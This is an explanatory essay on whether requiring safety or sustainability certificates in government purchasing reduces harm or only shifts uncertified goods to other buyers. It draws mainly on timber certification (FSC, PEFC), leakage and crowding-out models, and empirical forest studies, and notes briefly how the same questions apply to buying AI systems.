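# Safety certification requirements in procurement: do they reduce risky deployment or shift demand to uncertified substitutes?

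## What a certification requirement in purchasing is and what it is meant to change

A certification requirement is a rule that a buyer will accept only certified offers. Certification is a written statement, from a body other than the seller, that a product, producer or process meets a published standard. Governments have used such rules when buying timber, buildings and software, and could also use them when buying artificial intelligence. Supporters expect the rule to push producers towards safer practice without a law that binds the whole market. But the rule may only change who buys which goods.

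In January 2007, Germany's federal administration undertook to buy wood only from verifiably legal and sustainable forests, as the Federal Ministry for the Environment announced in *Federal Administration now only procuring wood from verifiably legal forest management* (2007). Officials would accept certificates from the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) and the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), or comparable proof in individual cases. The government kept the right to exclude a scheme for serious deficiencies, such as grounds to suspect illegal logging. It initially limited the rule to four years, but the obligation has continued beyond that period. The Thünen Institute, a federal research body, regularly checks the schemes, as described in its *Federal Government assesses forest certification schemes for public procurement*. Over 30 countries, most of them in the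 EU, have a similar timber purchasing policy or include timber specifications in a wider green one, according to WWF-UK's *Buying Right* (2018).

A ministry could write the same rule for AI and buy only systems that have passed a named safety evaluation, meaning a structured test of what a system can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. For both timber and AI, the ministry's own purchases will look better. But if other customers buy what the ministry turns away, it is much less clear that illegal logging will fall or that fewer dangerous AI systems will be in use.

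### Certification and its neighbours

ISO/IEC 17000, an international standard, defines the usual terms for checking products and firms against requirements. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, quotes its definition of certification as "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons". An attestation is a statement, issued after a review of evidence, that the object meets specified requirements. A third party is independent of both the maker and the user. According to a note in the 2020 edition, which Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces, such a statement does not in itself give any contractual or legal guarantee.

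Buyers want certificates because they often cannot check a product's qualities themselves. For example, a plank looks the same whether or not the logger had a permit. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "Potemkin attributes" for qualities that outsiders cannot observe without inside information. One of its examples is how extensively a developer tested an AI system.

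Four other arrangements resemble a certification requirement but work differently. One is the seller's own declaration that its product conforms, which is not certification under the ISO definition. Carnahan and Phelps write that buyers and regulators generally rely on declarations where non-conformity carries little risk, where suitable penalties exist, or where someone can take bad products off the market. Cihon and colleagues call it "self-certification" when the applicant and certifier are the same, and point out the conflict of interest.

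A licence is permission from a public authority. Under its Forest Law Enforcement, Governance and Trade (FLEGT) programme, the EU has signed binding trade agreements with some timber-producing countries. Once one of these countries has its licensing scheme running, its timber should arrive in the EU with a licence, which officials check at import. The licence concerns legality, whereas forest certificates also cover how well the owner manages the forest. British public buyers accept both, according to the *Timber Procurement Policy (TPP)*, guidance from the environment department, Defra.

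A market-access law bars the sale of non-compliant goods to any customer. The EU Timber Regulation, in effect since March 2013, puts duties on businesses that trade in timber even if they never sell to a government. A certification requirement in purchasing binds only covered buyers, such as the German ministries. A private builder is an uncovered buyer and may keep ordering what it ordered before.

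Finally, a price preference puts uncertified bids at a disadvantage, whereas a certification requirement excludes them whatever their price. Suppose a buyer takes 10 per cent off certified bids when comparing offers. A certified bid of 108 then counts as 97.2 and beats an uncertified bid of 100, but a certified bid of 115 counts as 103.5 and loses.

Actual rules seldom accept only a certificate. The *Guide to green public procurement of interior-floor coverings, panels, and doors*, from Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, sets a minimum criterion that bidders can meet with an FSC or PEFC certificate "or equivalent", or with proof of legality and sustainable forestry. Britain sorts evidence into Category A, certificates from approved schemes, and Category B, any other credible evidence, which officials judge case by case. A forest owner without a certificate can therefore still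 bid, but the rule is harder to enforce.

### Who sets the standard, who audits and who pays

A scheme owner writes the standard and the rules for applying it. Certification bodies send out auditors and issue certificates. An accreditation body checks that the certification bodies are competent and impartial.

*An overview of current knowledge about the impacts of forest management certification* (Romero, Putz and colleagues, 2013) describes the FSC procedure. A forest manager approaches a certification body, which reviews the management plan and sends a team to visit the forest and interview other stakeholders. The team lists what the manager must correct and by when. If the manager makes the changes, contracts for a full audit and passes it, the certification body recommends a certificate. Outsiders can object during a public comment period. The certificate lasts five years, with annual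 visits, and is suspended immediately if the manager fails to correct a major fault in time.

The business under audit pays the auditor, and the buyer pays only indirectly, through whatever the certificate adds to the price of the timber. This gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. The main check on the auditor is accreditation. In the mid-2000s FSC set up a separate accreditation body, Accreditation Services International, whose staff inspect the certification bodies every year and accompany their auditors into the field. A certification body with serious problems can lose its accreditation.

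The ministry needs to know that the forest is well run and that the wood in its door frames came from there. Firms that handle the wood on the way therefore hold chain-of-custody certificates. Under Defra's guidance, if a supplier in the middle has no certificate, the buyer may still use Category B evidence to show that the wood is legal and sustainable, but may not claim to have bought certified products.

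Cihon and colleagues divide the work similarly for AI. In their example, a corporation develops the system, an independent consulting firm assesses it, and a government agency certifies it.

### FSC and PEFC

The 1992 Earth Summit in Rio ended without an agreement to stop deforestation. A group of environmentalists, businesses and community leaders then set up FSC, a voluntary scheme. FSC US's *Our History* presents it as an alternative to boycotts of forest products, which had proved counterproductive because they lowered the value of forest land. An owner who cannot sell timber has more reason to clear the land for another use, so displacement was a concern from the start. The founding assembly met in Toronto in October 1993, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, and FSC became a legal entity in Mexico the following year, according to its own *Our History*. Members belong to an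 environmental, a social or an economic chamber. Each chamber has a third of the votes, split equally between members from the global North and South, according to FSC US.

PEFC followed in 1999, founded by twelve organisations of forest owners from twelve European countries (listed in PEFC's *From 12 to 81*, 2019). By PEFC's account, certification until then suited large owners, and small family owners could not afford it. But Dröge, Depoorter and colleagues (2025) write in *Does forest management certification halt forest loss at country level?* that forestry industry associations wanted a more flexible and industry-friendly alternative to FSC.

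The two schemes also set standards differently. FSC has ten principles and 57 criteria that apply everywhere as a minimum. PEFC endorses standards written by national bodies if they meet its benchmark. It can withdraw that endorsement, and in 2005 it suspended the Swiss system for about a year over three unmet requirements. Both schemes rely on third-party audits, but FSC has stricter rules on auditors' independence. Dröge and colleagues report that observers generally regard FSC as the more stringent scheme.

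By 2019 FSC certification covered over 200 million hectares, about 5 per cent of the world's forest, and PEFC certification covered 320 million hectares, or 7.9 per cent. Around 85 per cent of certified forest is in Europe and North America, although certification began in response to alarm about tropical deforestation.

### The intended chain

Supporters of a certification requirement rely on a chain with four links:

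1. The rule raises demand for certificates.
2. Producers seek certificates in order to keep or win covered buyers.
3. Certified producers behave more safely than they would have done otherwise.
4. Total harm falls.

WWF-UK describes a similar process for timber, in which government purchasers specify legal or sustainable wood, suppliers change where they buy, and the effect spreads beyond the government's own orders. The early steps depend on prices, since a producer will pay for an audit only if the extra sales justify the cost.

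The third link depends on additionality, a change in the producer's conduct that would not have happened without certification. A forest owner who already met the standard can get a certificate without changing anything. Cihon and colleagues identify two more ways a scheme can fail here. The certificate may be inaccurate because the holder does not meet the criteria, or the holder may meet criteria that do not serve the scheme's purpose.

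Even if every certified producer improves, the fourth link can still fail through displacement, which happens when purchases, production or harm move to places the requirement does not cover. Cihon and colleagues mention the "waterbed effect", named for the way pressing down on one part of a waterbed makes another part rise.

### Five routes of displacement

Buyers covered by a certification requirement may evade or neglect it. In 2002, Greenpeace complained about timber in a British government building project at 22 Whitehall, and a minister conceded in Parliament that the purchase had broken government policy (Hansard, 2002). The wood was sapele, a tropical hardwood, from Central Africa, and no independent certification of its sustainability was available. Such lapses are easy to miss. When WWF-UK (2006) surveyed British local councils, only three, or one in nine, collected any information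 on how much timber they bought.

Buyers the requirement doesn't cover may buy the uncertified goods that covered buyers give up. Suppose a region's sawmills sell 1,000 cubic metres of wood a year, 300 of them certified, and a ministry buys 100 of the uncertified cubic metres. Under the rule, the ministry buys 100 of the certified cubic metres instead. The private builders who used to buy that wood switch to the 100 uncertified cubic metres the ministry no longer buys, and loggers cut what they cut before. This is reshuffling, in which goods that were already certified go to covered buyers and production stays the same.

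Suppliers may also sell elsewhere, typically abroad. *Legality Constraints* (Masiero, Pettenella and Cerutti, 2015) covers trade in tropical logs, sawnwood, veneer and plywood from 2001 to 2013. Imports by Australia, the EU and the United States halved, while imports by emerging economies such as China and India held steady and later rose. All three of the markets where imports fell had adopted laws against illegal timber, though these laws govern market access, not purchasing. The pattern is consistent with suppliers redirecting sales, but it is weak evidence because the EU regulation took effect only in the last year of the data, and the paper calls the effects of the legality measures on market trends unclear.

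Buyers can also avoid a certification requirement by switching to a different material or class of product. Dovetail Partners report that some users of tropical timber began to substitute temperate species or non-wood products when they could not get documented assurance of legality. Whether the switch is good or bad depends on the harm the replacement does, and a forest standard does not cover steel or plastic.

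Buyers may instead accept a weaker certificate. Where a tender allows either FSC or PEFC, a supplier can choose whichever is easier to get. Germany allows either, and the Thünen Institute regards the two as equivalent because both fully meet the federal requirements, which would make the supplier's choice harmless. If FSC is stricter, however, allowing either puts less pressure on producers than an FSC-only rule would.

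### Measuring the effect

Evaluating a certification requirement means comparing the total harm from certified and uncertified goods with what it would have been without the rule. Suppose the rule leads suppliers to covered buyers to clear 100 fewer hectares of forest, but leads other producers to clear 60 more. The net reduction is 40 hectares, and leakage, the share of the apparent reduction that displacement cancels, is 60 per cent. If leakage reaches 100 per cent, the rule has not reduced total harm, and if it goes higher, the rule has increased it.

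The rule's effect is difficult to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Logging may fall because construction slumps, or rise because farmland becomes more valuable, and a before-and-after comparison would attribute either change to the rule. Romero and colleagues count only changes attributable to certification as its impacts, including unintended and indirect ones.

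Certificates are much easier to count, but more of them does not necessarily mean less forest loss. PEFC-certified forest grew from just over 100 million hectares in 2005 to 309 million at the end of 2018. Dröge and colleagues compared the certified share of forest with tree-cover loss in more than 113 countries between 2005 and 2019 and found no significant association for either scheme. They could not rule out local gains, because national averages can hide regional changes and public maps of certified forest are too coarse to show them. They also studied certification regardless of why forest owners sought it, so the result does not isolate the effect of government purchasing.

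## How the requirement changes prices, supply and demand

Whether a certification requirement reduces harm depends on where the extra certified goods come from and who buys the uncertified goods that buyers subject to it turn away. In a hypothetical market, suppliers sell 1,000 units a year, 300 certified and 700 uncertified. The government buys 200 units, of which 60 are certified, and private buyers take the other 800, of which 240 are certified. If the government then accepts only certified offers but still wants 200 units, it needs 140 more certified units and stops buying 140 uncertified ones.

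### Private buyers give up their certified units

Suppose private buyers do not care about the label, like the builders in the earlier sawmill example. They buy the 140 uncertified units that the government no longer wants, and the government buys 140 certified units that private buyers would otherwise have bought. Uncertified sales are still 700, so leakage is 100 per cent.

Such reshuffling can meet the whole new need only if uncovered buyers who are indifferent to the label already buy at least as many certified units as the covered buyers lack. Here private buyers buy 240 certified units and the government lacks 140, so there would be enough even if 100 of the 240 went to people who insisted on a certificate. If the government instead bought 400 units, 120 of them certified, it would need 280 more certified units. Private buyers would have only 180 to give up, so someone would have to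 certify at least another 100.

If the government merely swapped goods with buyers who don't value certification, the price of certified goods would hardly rise. A requirement that costs the government nothing extra may therefore be a bad sign, because it could mean that only such a swap has taken place. But the price would also stay about the same if producers could meet the standard at very low cost.

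### New producers enter and the old ones stay

Now suppose that private buyers of certified goods do want the label and keep buying their 240 units. New producers enter and supply the government's 140 units at the going price for certified goods. The existing producers of uncertified goods still have 700 units to sell, but private buyers want only 560 at the old price, so the price of uncertified goods falls.

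How far it falls depends on elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity supplied or demanded when the price changes by one per cent. Take a supply elasticity of 1 and a demand elasticity of −0.5. When the price falls by 1 per cent, producers offer 1 per cent less and private buyers take 0.5 per cent more. Let p be the proportional change in the uncertified price, and treat both responses as straight lines:

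Supply = 700 × (1 + p)

Private demand = 560 × (1 − 0.5p)

The market settles where the two are equal:

700 + 700p = 560 − 280p

980p = −140

p = −1/7

The price drops by about 14 per cent. Producers cut their output from 700 to 600, and private buyers raise their purchases from 560 to 600. The government gave up 140 uncertified units and private buyers took 40 more, so uncertified sales fell by only 100. If certified units do no harm at all, leakage is 40/140, or about 29 per cent. (Straight lines are only an approximation for a price change this large. Curves with constant elasticity give sales of 603.)

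Total sales have also risen, to 1,040 units (440 certified and 600 uncertified), which matters if certified goods still do some harm. Suppose each certified unit does a fraction h of the harm of an uncertified one. Selling 100 fewer uncertified units reduces harm by 100, and selling 140 more certified units adds 140h, so total harm rises if h exceeds 100/140, or about 0.71. In this market, it would therefore rise if certified units were only 20 per cent less harmful than uncertified ones (h = 0.8).

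### Existing producers convert

The best result comes when existing producers bring 140 of their own uncertified units up to the standard. Uncertified supply then falls by as much as uncertified demand, leaving 560 units for private buyers who want 560, so the price should not change and nothing leaks. Filewod and McCarney (2023), in *Avoiding leakage from nature-based offsets by design*, make the same point about carbon projects. A producer who pollutes less per unit while selling as much as before need not push production elsewhere. They warn, though, that a more efficient method can lower prices and so raise output.

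This result also depends on whether the requirement makes the 140 units safer than they would otherwise have been. If they already met the standard, uncertified sales would still fall to 560, but harm would not fall.

| | Certified sales | Uncertified sales | Total sales | Uncertified price | Leakage if certified units do no harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | | |
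| Private buyers swap | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | unchanged | 100% |
| New producers enter | 440 | 600 | 1,040 | down 14% | 29% |
| Existing producers convert | 440 | 560 | 1,000 | unchanged | 0% |

### Withdrawing demand and withdrawing supply

When new producers enter, the size of the leak depends mostly on the two elasticities. For a small change they are all that matters. Let Q be the quantity of uncertified goods sold, Es the supply elasticity, Ed the demand elasticity (a negative number, so |Ed| is its size), and g the small amount that covered buyers stop buying. The change in supply must equal the change in total demand:

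Q × Es × p = −g − Q × |Ed| × p

p = −g / [Q × (Es + |Ed|)]

Other buyers respond to the lower price by taking Q × |Ed| × |p| more. As a share of g, this gives the offset when a buyer withdraws demand:

**|Ed| / (Es + |Ed|)**

With a supply elasticity of 1 and a demand elasticity of −0.5, the offset is one third. It was only 29 per cent in the worked example because the government had been buying a fifth of the uncertified goods, so when it stopped, fewer buyers were left to respond to the lower price.

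A logging restriction removes supply instead. Customers want as much wood as before, there is less of it, and the price rises. Other loggers then cut more. If the restriction removes a small amount s, the same steps give p = s / [Q × (Es + |Ed|)], and other producers replace this share of what it removed:

**Es / (Es + |Ed|)**

With the same elasticities, that is two thirds. *It's time to fix the biodiversity leak* (Balmford, Ball and colleagues) describes such a case in the US Pacific Northwest, where logging restrictions in old-growth forest reduced the harvest and higher prices led to more logging elsewhere in North America.

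The first formula applies to a purchasing rule because the rule doesn't forbid anyone to produce. Makers of uncertified goods lose one customer, and any displaced harm comes from other customers who buy more at the lower price. *Estimating Leakage from Forest Carbon Sequestration Programs* (Murray, McCarl and Lee, 2004) reports that Stavins (1997) drew much the same distinction for climate policy. Countries that restrict their own industries shift production abroad, while countries that use less fuel lower its world price and so encourage others to burn more.

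Using the wrong formula can give a badly wrong answer. Murray and colleagues use a supply elasticity of 0.46 and a demand elasticity of −0.06 for North American softwood. With these values, the formula for withdrawn supply gives an offset of about 88 per cent, and the formula for withdrawn demand gives about 12 per cent. The 12 per cent is probably too low for a certification requirement. Demand for all lumber hardly responds to price because builders need it, but they can switch between certified and uncertified lumber if one becomes cheaper, so demand for uncertified lumber alone should be more elastic.

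When supply is elastic, meaning producers can easily cut back or expand, a purchasing rule causes little leakage but a logging restriction causes a lot. In the first months of a purchasing rule, other buyers may absorb most of the timber the government refuses, because a sawmill with a full yard will sell at almost any price. After a few years, the owner may have closed the mill or planted something else.

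### The fuller formula

Murray and colleagues wrote their formula for forest reserves, where a government or a carbon project stops the harvest on some land. It therefore extends the withdrawn-supply case:

L = (100 × e × γ × C_N) / ([e − E × (1 + γ × φ)] × C_R)

L is leakage in per cent, e is the supply elasticity, and E is the demand elasticity, which is again negative. C_R is the carbon saved per unit of timber left standing in the reserve, and C_N is the carbon lost per unit cut elsewhere. The substitution parameter γ runs from 0, when no other timber can replace the reserve's, to 1, when any other timber can replace it equally well. φ is the reserve's former output divided by the output of all the other forests. Filewod and McCarney describe φ as the share of total supply that the project restricts, which is slightly different. A reserve that used to supply 10 units out of 110 has a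 φ of 0.10 but supplied 9 per cent of the total.

Murray and colleagues give an example with e = 1, E = −1, φ = 0.10, γ = 1 and equal carbon densities. The formula then gives 100/2.1, or just under 48 per cent, which they print as 47. If γ is 1, the carbon densities are equal and φ is close to zero, the formula reduces to Es / (Es + |Ed|).

Leakage can exceed 100 per cent when it is measured in carbon. If the replacement timber comes from forests that lose twice as much carbon per unit cut, leakage is twice as high as it would be if measured in timber. The same correction applies to a purchasing rule. If private buyers use the rejected goods more dangerously than the government did, counting units understates leakage.

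The substitution term counts wood of the same species from other sites as a substitute, so leakage from a mahogany reserve may not be small even though few other species can closely replace mahogany. Murray and colleagues point out that mahogany grows in many places. Buyers who cannot get it from one site in Bolivia may look for it elsewhere in Bolivia or in Brazil, and if no other species will do, they will keep looking even at a higher price.

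They also argue that small projects cannot ignore leakage. In their formula, a smaller φ gives a larger proportional leak, because a small restriction raises the price too little to discourage many buyers. The same is true of purchasing rules. If covered buyers account for a share k of uncertified purchases, the offset is |Ed|(1 − k) / [Es + |Ed|(1 − k)]. With the elasticities used above, it is 29 per cent when k is one fifth and 33 per cent when k is close to zero. If a town council stops buying uncertified products, their price falls only slightly, but every other buyer in the market gets the lower price, and together they take up a third of what the council gave up.

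Leakage is still hard to predict. Filewod and McCarney applied the formula to a forest project in British Columbia and estimated leakage of about 69 per cent. When they varied the elasticities by 25 per cent, the estimate ranged from 58 to about 78 per cent, and published estimates of those elasticities differ between regions by far more than 25 per cent. The formulas are more useful for identifying which conditions raise or lower leakage than for forecasting its size.

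### Crowding out private buyers

We have assumed so far that new producers will supply certified goods at the going price. In practice, the producers who can meet a standard most cheaply have often done so already, and the next ones will want a higher price. Marron (1997) makes an influential argument in *Buying Green* that if each additional unit costs more to produce, the government's extra orders raise the price of the greener product, and private buyers buy less of it. This drop in private purchases, which economists call crowding out, counteracts the increase in government purchases.

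The 1,000-unit market can include this. Give certified goods the same elasticities, 1 for supply and −0.5 for private demand. The government now wants 200 units and private buyers want 240 at the old price, so the market balances when:

300 × (1 + p) = 200 + 240 × (1 − 0.5p)

The certified price rises by a third. Producers supply 400 certified units rather than 440, and private buyers take 200 rather than 240. Suppose private buyers replace those 40 units with uncertified goods. Private demand for uncertified goods then starts at 600 units rather than 560. The uncertified price falls by 10 per cent and sales settle at 630. The government has replaced 140 uncertified units, but total uncertified sales fall by only 70, so half the apparent gain is lost. In a pure swap the whole gain is lost, because private buyers who don't care about the label give up certified goods at the slightest rise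 in price.

Marron also allows for the opposite result, in which the government's orders lower the price of greener goods and draw private buyers in. This may happen if the goods become cheaper to make as output grows, for example because producers spread the cost of new equipment over more units. In his analysis, a change in the two products' market shares usually reduces environmental costs, but total production can rise or fall, and in some circumstances green purchasing increases environmental damage.

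Marron considers a government that buys one product rather than another. Later work examines whether a polluting firm will change its technology to bid. Lundberg, Marklund and Strömbäck (2016), in *Is Environmental Policy by Public Procurement Effective?*, find that public purchasing has limited potential to achieve environmental objectives and can even be counterproductive. They consider it crucial that the standard go beyond the polluting firms' current technology.

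Lundberg and Marklund (2016), in *Influence of Green Public Procurement on Bids and Prices*, set out three conditions for a standard to bring a benefit. The standard must be stricter than what polluting firms already do, at least one of those firms must find it worth investing to meet it, and the government must be willing to pay more. In their example with four potential suppliers, two already qualify under a mild standard. Under a stricter one, all four would have to invest, and the rule has an effect if at least one does.

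Lundberg and Marklund examined whether environmental criteria raised bids for Swedish cleaning contracts from 2008 to 2010. If suppliers had to spend money to meet the criteria, their bids should have been higher. Four of the six categories of criteria made no detectable difference to any bids, and only requirements on chemicals raised the winning ones. The most likely explanation is that most of the criteria required only what cleaning firms were already doing, though bids could also have stayed the same because nobody enforced the criteria.

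A tax on pollution would avoid part of this problem because it applies to every producer. As Brännlund, Lundberg and Marklund point out in *Assessment of Green Public Procurement as a Policy Tool*, a purchasing rule does not restrict firms that do not bid.

### The supplier's decision

A supplier facing a certification requirement can stop selling to the customers it covers, make a separate certified line for them, or bring everything it sells up to the standard. Suppose a firm sells 20 units to the government and 80 to private buyers, and earns 10 on each. Meeting the standard adds 2 to the cost of each unit, and the certificate costs 50 however many units it covers. Running two lines costs another 60 for separate storage, records and production runs. Nobody pays more for certified goods.

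If the firm stops selling to the government, it earns 80 × 10 = 800. If it runs two lines, it earns 800 from private buyers and 20 × 8 = 160 from the government, less 110 in fixed costs, for a total of 850. If it upgrades everything, it earns 100 × 8 = 800, less 50, for a total of 750. So it runs two lines. The table shows what happens when one cost changes.

| The firm's profit if it... | Costs as above | Standard adds only 0.5 per unit | Certificate costs 150 |
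|---|---|---|---|
| gives up government sales | 800 | 800 | **800** |
| runs two lines | **850** | 880 | 750 |
| upgrades everything | 750 | **900** | 650 |

Upgrading every unit is cheaper than running two lines when the extra cost per unit, multiplied by the number of units sold to uncovered buyers, is less than the cost of keeping the lines separate. If the upgrade costs 2 per unit, upgrading the private units costs 160, while a second line costs 60. At 0.5 per unit, upgrading them costs 40, and private buyers get the better product without having asked for it. A premium from private buyers would make a single line more attractive still. A standard that concerns the product's design would have the same effect, since a firm that has paid to fix a design once can often use it in every unit at little extra cost, as with software.

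Whether the firm certifies depends largely on the size of the covered market. If a certificate costs 150 and the government buys 20 units, the firm gives up the government's business. If the government bought 40, the firm would certify, because two lines would bring in 910. Several governments can together create a market of that size by accepting the same certificate, but if each demands its own, the firm pays the fixed cost several times. Small suppliers are at a disadvantage because they have fewer sales to spread the fixed cost over.

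The government can also pay more. In the last column of the table, a premium of just over 2.50 on each of its 20 units would make a second line worthwhile for the firm. *Its not easy being green* (2026), a study of US federal contracts, finds that much of the premium on green contracts reflects the upfront investment needed to meet the standards, and that differences in contract size or quality do not explain it. But a premium paid only on the government's units gives the firm no reason to upgrade the other 80.

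These decisions determine how many uncertified units are sold in the 1,000-unit market. In this example, five equal firms make the 700 uncertified units, and each sells 28 to the government and 112 to private buyers. If all five open a second line for the government, they convert 140 units and uncertified sales fall to 560. If all five give up the government's business and new producers take it over, the uncertified price falls and uncertified sales settle at 600. Spillover, meaning adoption of the standard where the rule does not require it, can reduce uncertified sales further. If two of the five firms upgrade all their output, they produce 280 certified units. The government buys 140, private buyers take the other 140 at the ordinary price, and uncertified sales fall to 420.

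### Fewer bidders, higher prices

When some suppliers stop competing for contracts that require certification, those that remain can charge more. Suppose three firms could fill a contract at costs of 100, 104 and 112. The cheapest firm wins by bidding slightly under 104. If the firm with costs of 104 decides not to certify, the cheapest firm can bid slightly under 112 and still win. The government then pays about 8 more, and none of it goes towards meeting the standard. A high premium for certified products is therefore poor evidence that the requirement has made producers safer.

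A strict standard makes this worse because it costs the most to meet, although it is the only kind that changes what producers do. Lundberg and Marklund, in *Public procurement as an environmental policy instrument of control*, warn that if the costs are high, too few suppliers may adapt and take part, and the environmental effect will be small. They add that EU procurement law may restrict very demanding criteria, because requirements must be in proportion to what the authority is buying. Brännlund and colleagues argue that the loss of competition could cancel the environmental gain. An authority on a fixed budget must also cover the higher price by buying fewer units or cutting another service.

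The shortage of bidders may be temporary. A firm that stayed out when the winning bid was 104 may reconsider at 112, particularly if the contract is large and the government will require the same certificate next time.

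## Whether certified producers behave differently

A certification requirement makes producers safer only if they change something to get the certificate. Certified forests often look better than uncertified ones, but some already did before they were audited.

### Why better producers certify first

Suppose three forest owners clear 2, 6 and 10 hectares a year, and a standard allows 2. Meeting it would cost the first owner nothing, the second 80 and the third 200. The certificate brings in 150 of extra profit and the audit costs 50, so the first two owners apply. Each certified forest now loses 8 hectares a year less than the uncertified one. But certification has saved only 4 hectares a year, all in the second owner's forest, which is an average of 2 for each certified forest. If the certificate brought in only 120, the first owner alone would apply. The certified forest would still lose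 6 hectares a year less than the average of the other two, even though certification had saved nothing.

Producers who already meet a standard are the cheapest to certify, so certified and uncertified producers differ even before certification. Rana and Sills (2017), in *Does certification change the trajectory of tree cover in working forests*, describe this selection problem in tropical logging, where certification may appeal most to companies that already have a good environmental record. Size, export sales and pressure from campaigners also influence who applies, and any of these can affect deforestation directly.

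If a government purchasing rule made the certificate worth 300, the third owner would apply too and would clear 8 hectares less. The forest studies below mostly concern firms that sought certification for other reasons, such as access to export markets. A purchasing rule could therefore have a larger effect than those studies found if it makes certification valuable enough to attract poor performers, or a smaller one if existing certificate holders can easily satisfy it.

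### Separating selection from effect

Researchers can match each certified forest with an uncertified one that resembles it in ways that affect clearing, such as slope or distance from roads, sawmills and cities. They can match only on recorded characteristics, so if certified managers are simply more conscientious, the estimated effect of certification will include the effect of their conscientiousness.

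Difference-in-differences compares changes instead of levels. If annual forest loss falls from 2 to 1 per cent in certified forests and from 3 to 2.5 per cent in uncertified ones, the estimated effect of certification is the 1-point fall minus the half-point fall, or half a percentage point. A manager's lasting conscientiousness cancels out because it was present both before and after certification. The method assumes that both groups would have followed parallel trends without certification, which researchers can check only for the years before it.

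Synthetic control suits cases with only a few certified forests. The researcher builds a weighted mix of uncertified forests, perhaps 60 per cent of one and 40 per cent of another, whose tree cover before certification closely matched that of the certified forest. Any gap in tree cover that opens between the mix and the certified forest after certification is the estimated effect. To see whether chance could produce such a gap, the researcher repeats the method on forests that were never certified.

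All three methods can still give wrong results if something else changed when the producer was certified. For example, a new owner might seek a certificate and also, for unrelated reasons, stop clearing land.

### What happened in certified forests

The clearest gains come from Chile, where timber companies were replacing natural forest with pine and eucalyptus plantations. Heilmayr and Lambin (2016), in *Impacts of nonstate, market-driven governance on Chilean forests*, combined matching with difference-in-differences to compare company properties in 1986–2001 and 2001–2011. Some properties had FSC certificates, and others had certificates from CERTFOR, a national scheme that the forestry trade association helped develop and PEFC later endorsed. Others came under the Joint Solutions Project, a 2003 agreement in which two large timber firms promised environmental groups and the retailer Home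 Depot to stop clearing natural forest.

On properties with only FSC certification, the scheme lowered the annual rate of conversion by 0.87 percentage points, a large effect given that the average rate across all the properties was a little over 2 per cent. The Joint Solutions Project alone lowered the rate by 0.51 points, and CERTFOR had the smallest effect of the three. Together, the schemes cut conversion by between 2 and 23 per cent. That combined result was no longer statistically significant once Heilmayr and Lambin accounted for similarities among properties owned by the same company, but the separate results for FSC and the Joint Solutions Project remained significant.

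Selection was visible here too, because FSC properties had cleared less forest than other participating properties before certification. FSC also restricted certificates for plantations that had replaced natural forest, which would have kept out some of the worst performers.

All three Chilean schemes banned conversion outright. A cut of at most 23 per cent therefore suggests that many participants did not comply, although the later period includes some years before the schemes began. The weak result for CERTFOR is also relevant to Germany's decision to treat FSC and PEFC as equivalent because both meet its written requirements. The schemes in Chile had roughly the same written bans, but their results differed.

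*Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia* (Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak, 2015) compared changes over time in two groups of villages in Indonesian Borneo, those overlapping four FSC-certified logging concessions and those in uncertified ones. The villages were matched on features such as poverty, population density, slope and distance from mills. Between 2000 and 2008, certification reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points. It also increased perforation, meaning clearings inside otherwise continuous forest, by an average of 4 square kilometres. The results come from only four certified concessions, and most of the firms had completed certification only around 2006.

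Rana and Sills applied synthetic control to ten certified forests in Brazil, Gabon and Indonesia, including three of the four Indonesian concessions that Miteva and colleagues studied. Their estimates suggest less deforestation in most years, but few of the effects are statistically significant. In the three forests where the synthetic comparison fitted best, certification reduced deforestation in the first year afterwards and again in 2012, significantly so in Brazil and Indonesia. In Brazil, certification consistently reduced small patches of lost tree cover, which probably came from logging, but not large patches, which probably came from farming. This makes sense if certified loggers cut more carefully but cannot keep farmers out.

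Rana and Sills's later study, *Inviting oversight* (2024), covers a longer period, from 2001 to 2019. It examines forests in the Brazilian Amazon states of Pará and Rondônia, all legally designated for sustainable management. They found strong selection into certification. After matching small areas of certified forest with similar uncertified areas, they still found that certification made deforestation less likely, though the result was not robust in every region.

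Rico-Straffon, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forest concessions and eco-certifications in the Peruvian Amazon*, followed 513 logging concessions from 1986 to 2018, of which 32 had FSC certification at some point. Certified and uncertified concessions had similar average forest loss even before certification began. Using difference-in-differences, they estimated that certification lowered annual forest loss by 0.048 percentage points (standard error 0.026), which is not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.07 percentage points or more, so a small benefit remains possible but a large one is unlikely.

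The evidence from Cameroon is hard to interpret because there was little deforestation to prevent. Panlasigui, Rico and colleagues used satellite data for 2000 to 2013 in *Impacts of certification, uncertified concessions, hunting zones and protected areas* and found little forest loss in certified concessions, uncertified concessions or protected areas. Uncertified concessions seemed to reduce loss where the pressure to clear land was higher, perhaps because a company with logging rights has its own reasons to keep other people out.

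*Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter) followed matched forests in Mexico over time and found no statistically significant effect of FSC certification on deforestation. *Has Forest Certification Reduced Forest Degradation in Sweden?* (Villalobos, Coria and Nordén, 2018) studied small private owners and also found that certification had not improved any of the environmental outcomes it measured. It concluded that the schemes needed tighter standards and stronger enforcement.

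A systematic review for the Green Climate Fund, a UN-backed fund for climate projects in developing countries, found little sound evidence on the effects of certification. *Effectiveness of certification and land tenure interventions to conserve forests* (Doswald, Murat and Prowse, 2025) identified only five studies of certification in developing countries that met its criteria. The studies measured outcomes too differently to average, and their results were mixed. Two, the Indonesian village study and one of shade-grown coffee in Ethiopia, found less deforestation. The review leaves out the Chilean and Peruvian studies, but including them would not make the overall result much clearer, since one result was positive and the other null.

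Reviews that accept weaker study designs report more favourable results. Wolff and Schweinle (2022), in *Effectiveness and Economic Viability of Forest Certification*, counted 54 per cent of results on deforestation as positive and 46 per cent as neutral. On forest degradation, which includes damage to wildlife and soils in standing forest, 70 per cent were positive. Some of this difference may be real, because tropical loggers often cut only some trees, and a certified logger who damages fewer of the others may do much less harm without changing the deforestation figures. But many studies of degradation do not account for selection into certification, and the Swedish study, which did, found no effect.

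The better studies support a modest effect of certification in some places, but they do not show that certification causes the whole difference between certified and uncertified forests.

### When a certificate only advertises existing practice

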